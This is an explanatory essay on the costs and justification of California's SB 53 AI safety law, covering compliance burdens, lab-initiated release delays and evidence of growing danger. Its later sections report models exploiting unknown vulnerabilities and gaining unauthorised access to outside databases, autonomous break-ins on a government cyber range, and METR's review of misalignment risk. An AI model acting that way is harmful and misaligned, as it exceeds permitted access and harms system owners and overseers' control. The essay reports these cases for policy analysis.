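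Some estimates of the cost of AI regulation come from laws very different from SB 53. A commentary in Fortune (2026) blamed a patchwork of state laws for crushing start-ups, and cited industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems. Most of the requirements it described, such as bias audits and record-keeping, were for hiring tools. Such laws affect small companies in a way that SB 53 does not. Newsom had wanted rules to take account of how people use AI, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that regulating uses can be more onerous than regulating models, since it discourages customers from adopting AI.

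Ball also argued, with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that Congress should set the rules because one state's view of acceptable risk may not match the country's. Salib answered that a single state safety law can't create a patchwork of state rules, and that other states could copy a good one. He has been mostly right so far, since New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53.

### SB 53 in its first year

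Nobody seems to have published measurements of how SB 53 affects costs or the pace of research. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warned that the law's transparency reports could be a heavy burden and expose trade secrets, but companies are allowed to redact those secrets. Brookings listed the recurring duties as annual updates to the safety framework, quarterly summaries for regulators, and incident reports. A company with more than $500 million in revenue can handle these duties with a small team.

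*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. After the veto of SB 1047, Ball had similarly proposed breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, both of which are in SB 53.

AI has advanced quickly in the year since SB 53 passed. In October 2026 Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model that it called the most capable American open model yet, according to Patience. The release is evidence against the idea that any safety law will end open releases. It doesn't show what would have happened under SB 1047, which would have made Meta responsible for many modified copies. No one can observe how fast AI would have advanced without SB 53, but a large effect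 is unlikely because the law's duties are light.

The labs themselves chose the clearest delays of autumn 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). On November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

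No law required either delay. Moses (2026) observed in November, in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, that California law sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release. The labs may partly have been trying to avoid lawsuits or stricter laws, but that is weak grounds for attributing these weeks of delay to SB 53.

### Whether the danger justifies the cost

Whether a safety rule justifies its compliance costs depends heavily on how great the danger is. As a rough illustration, suppose ten developers each spend $2 million a year on compliance, or $20 million in all. SB 1047's financial threshold for treating a cyberattack as a critical harm was $500 million of damage. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented one attack of that size every 25 years, or one $10 billion disaster every 500 years. If it prevented nothing, the $20 million a year would be wasted. This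 calculation leaves out deaths, which strengthen the case for the rule, and lost innovation, which weakens it.

In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that SB 1047 dealt with "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks". That objection is much weaker now. Ziosi (2026) reports in *Trust but Verify* that models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI. Wiener considers that gap a mistake.

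Test results support the same conclusion. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The conditions favoured the attackers: the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with a competent security team would be harder to break into. Still, cyberattacks carried out by AI are one of the dangers named in SB 1047.

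The evidence is less alarming about the risk that models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, this risk was low for its models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. That conclusion may not hold as models improve. METR also called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

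That criticism is a problem for SB 53, which relies on developers to assess their own models. Critics of the law could conclude that the reports are expensive paperwork, while supporters could conclude that the state needs outside inspectors. California is moving towards outside inspection. According to Moses, Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and kill switches. In 2024 Aaronson guessed that many technology leaders opposed even a mild bill because they expected stricter ones to follow. Newsom's order gives that fear some support, but the danger from AI has also grown since 2024.

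Ball acknowledged that his dispute over SB 1047 grew out of a deeper disagreement about existential risk. But people who agree on the danger could still disagree about which companies a law should cover. As training gets cheaper, a model that costs $50 million to train may one day do what the most dangerous models do now, and a law with a $100 million threshold wouldn't cover it. Lowering the threshold would extend the law to the start-ups that the critics want to protect.
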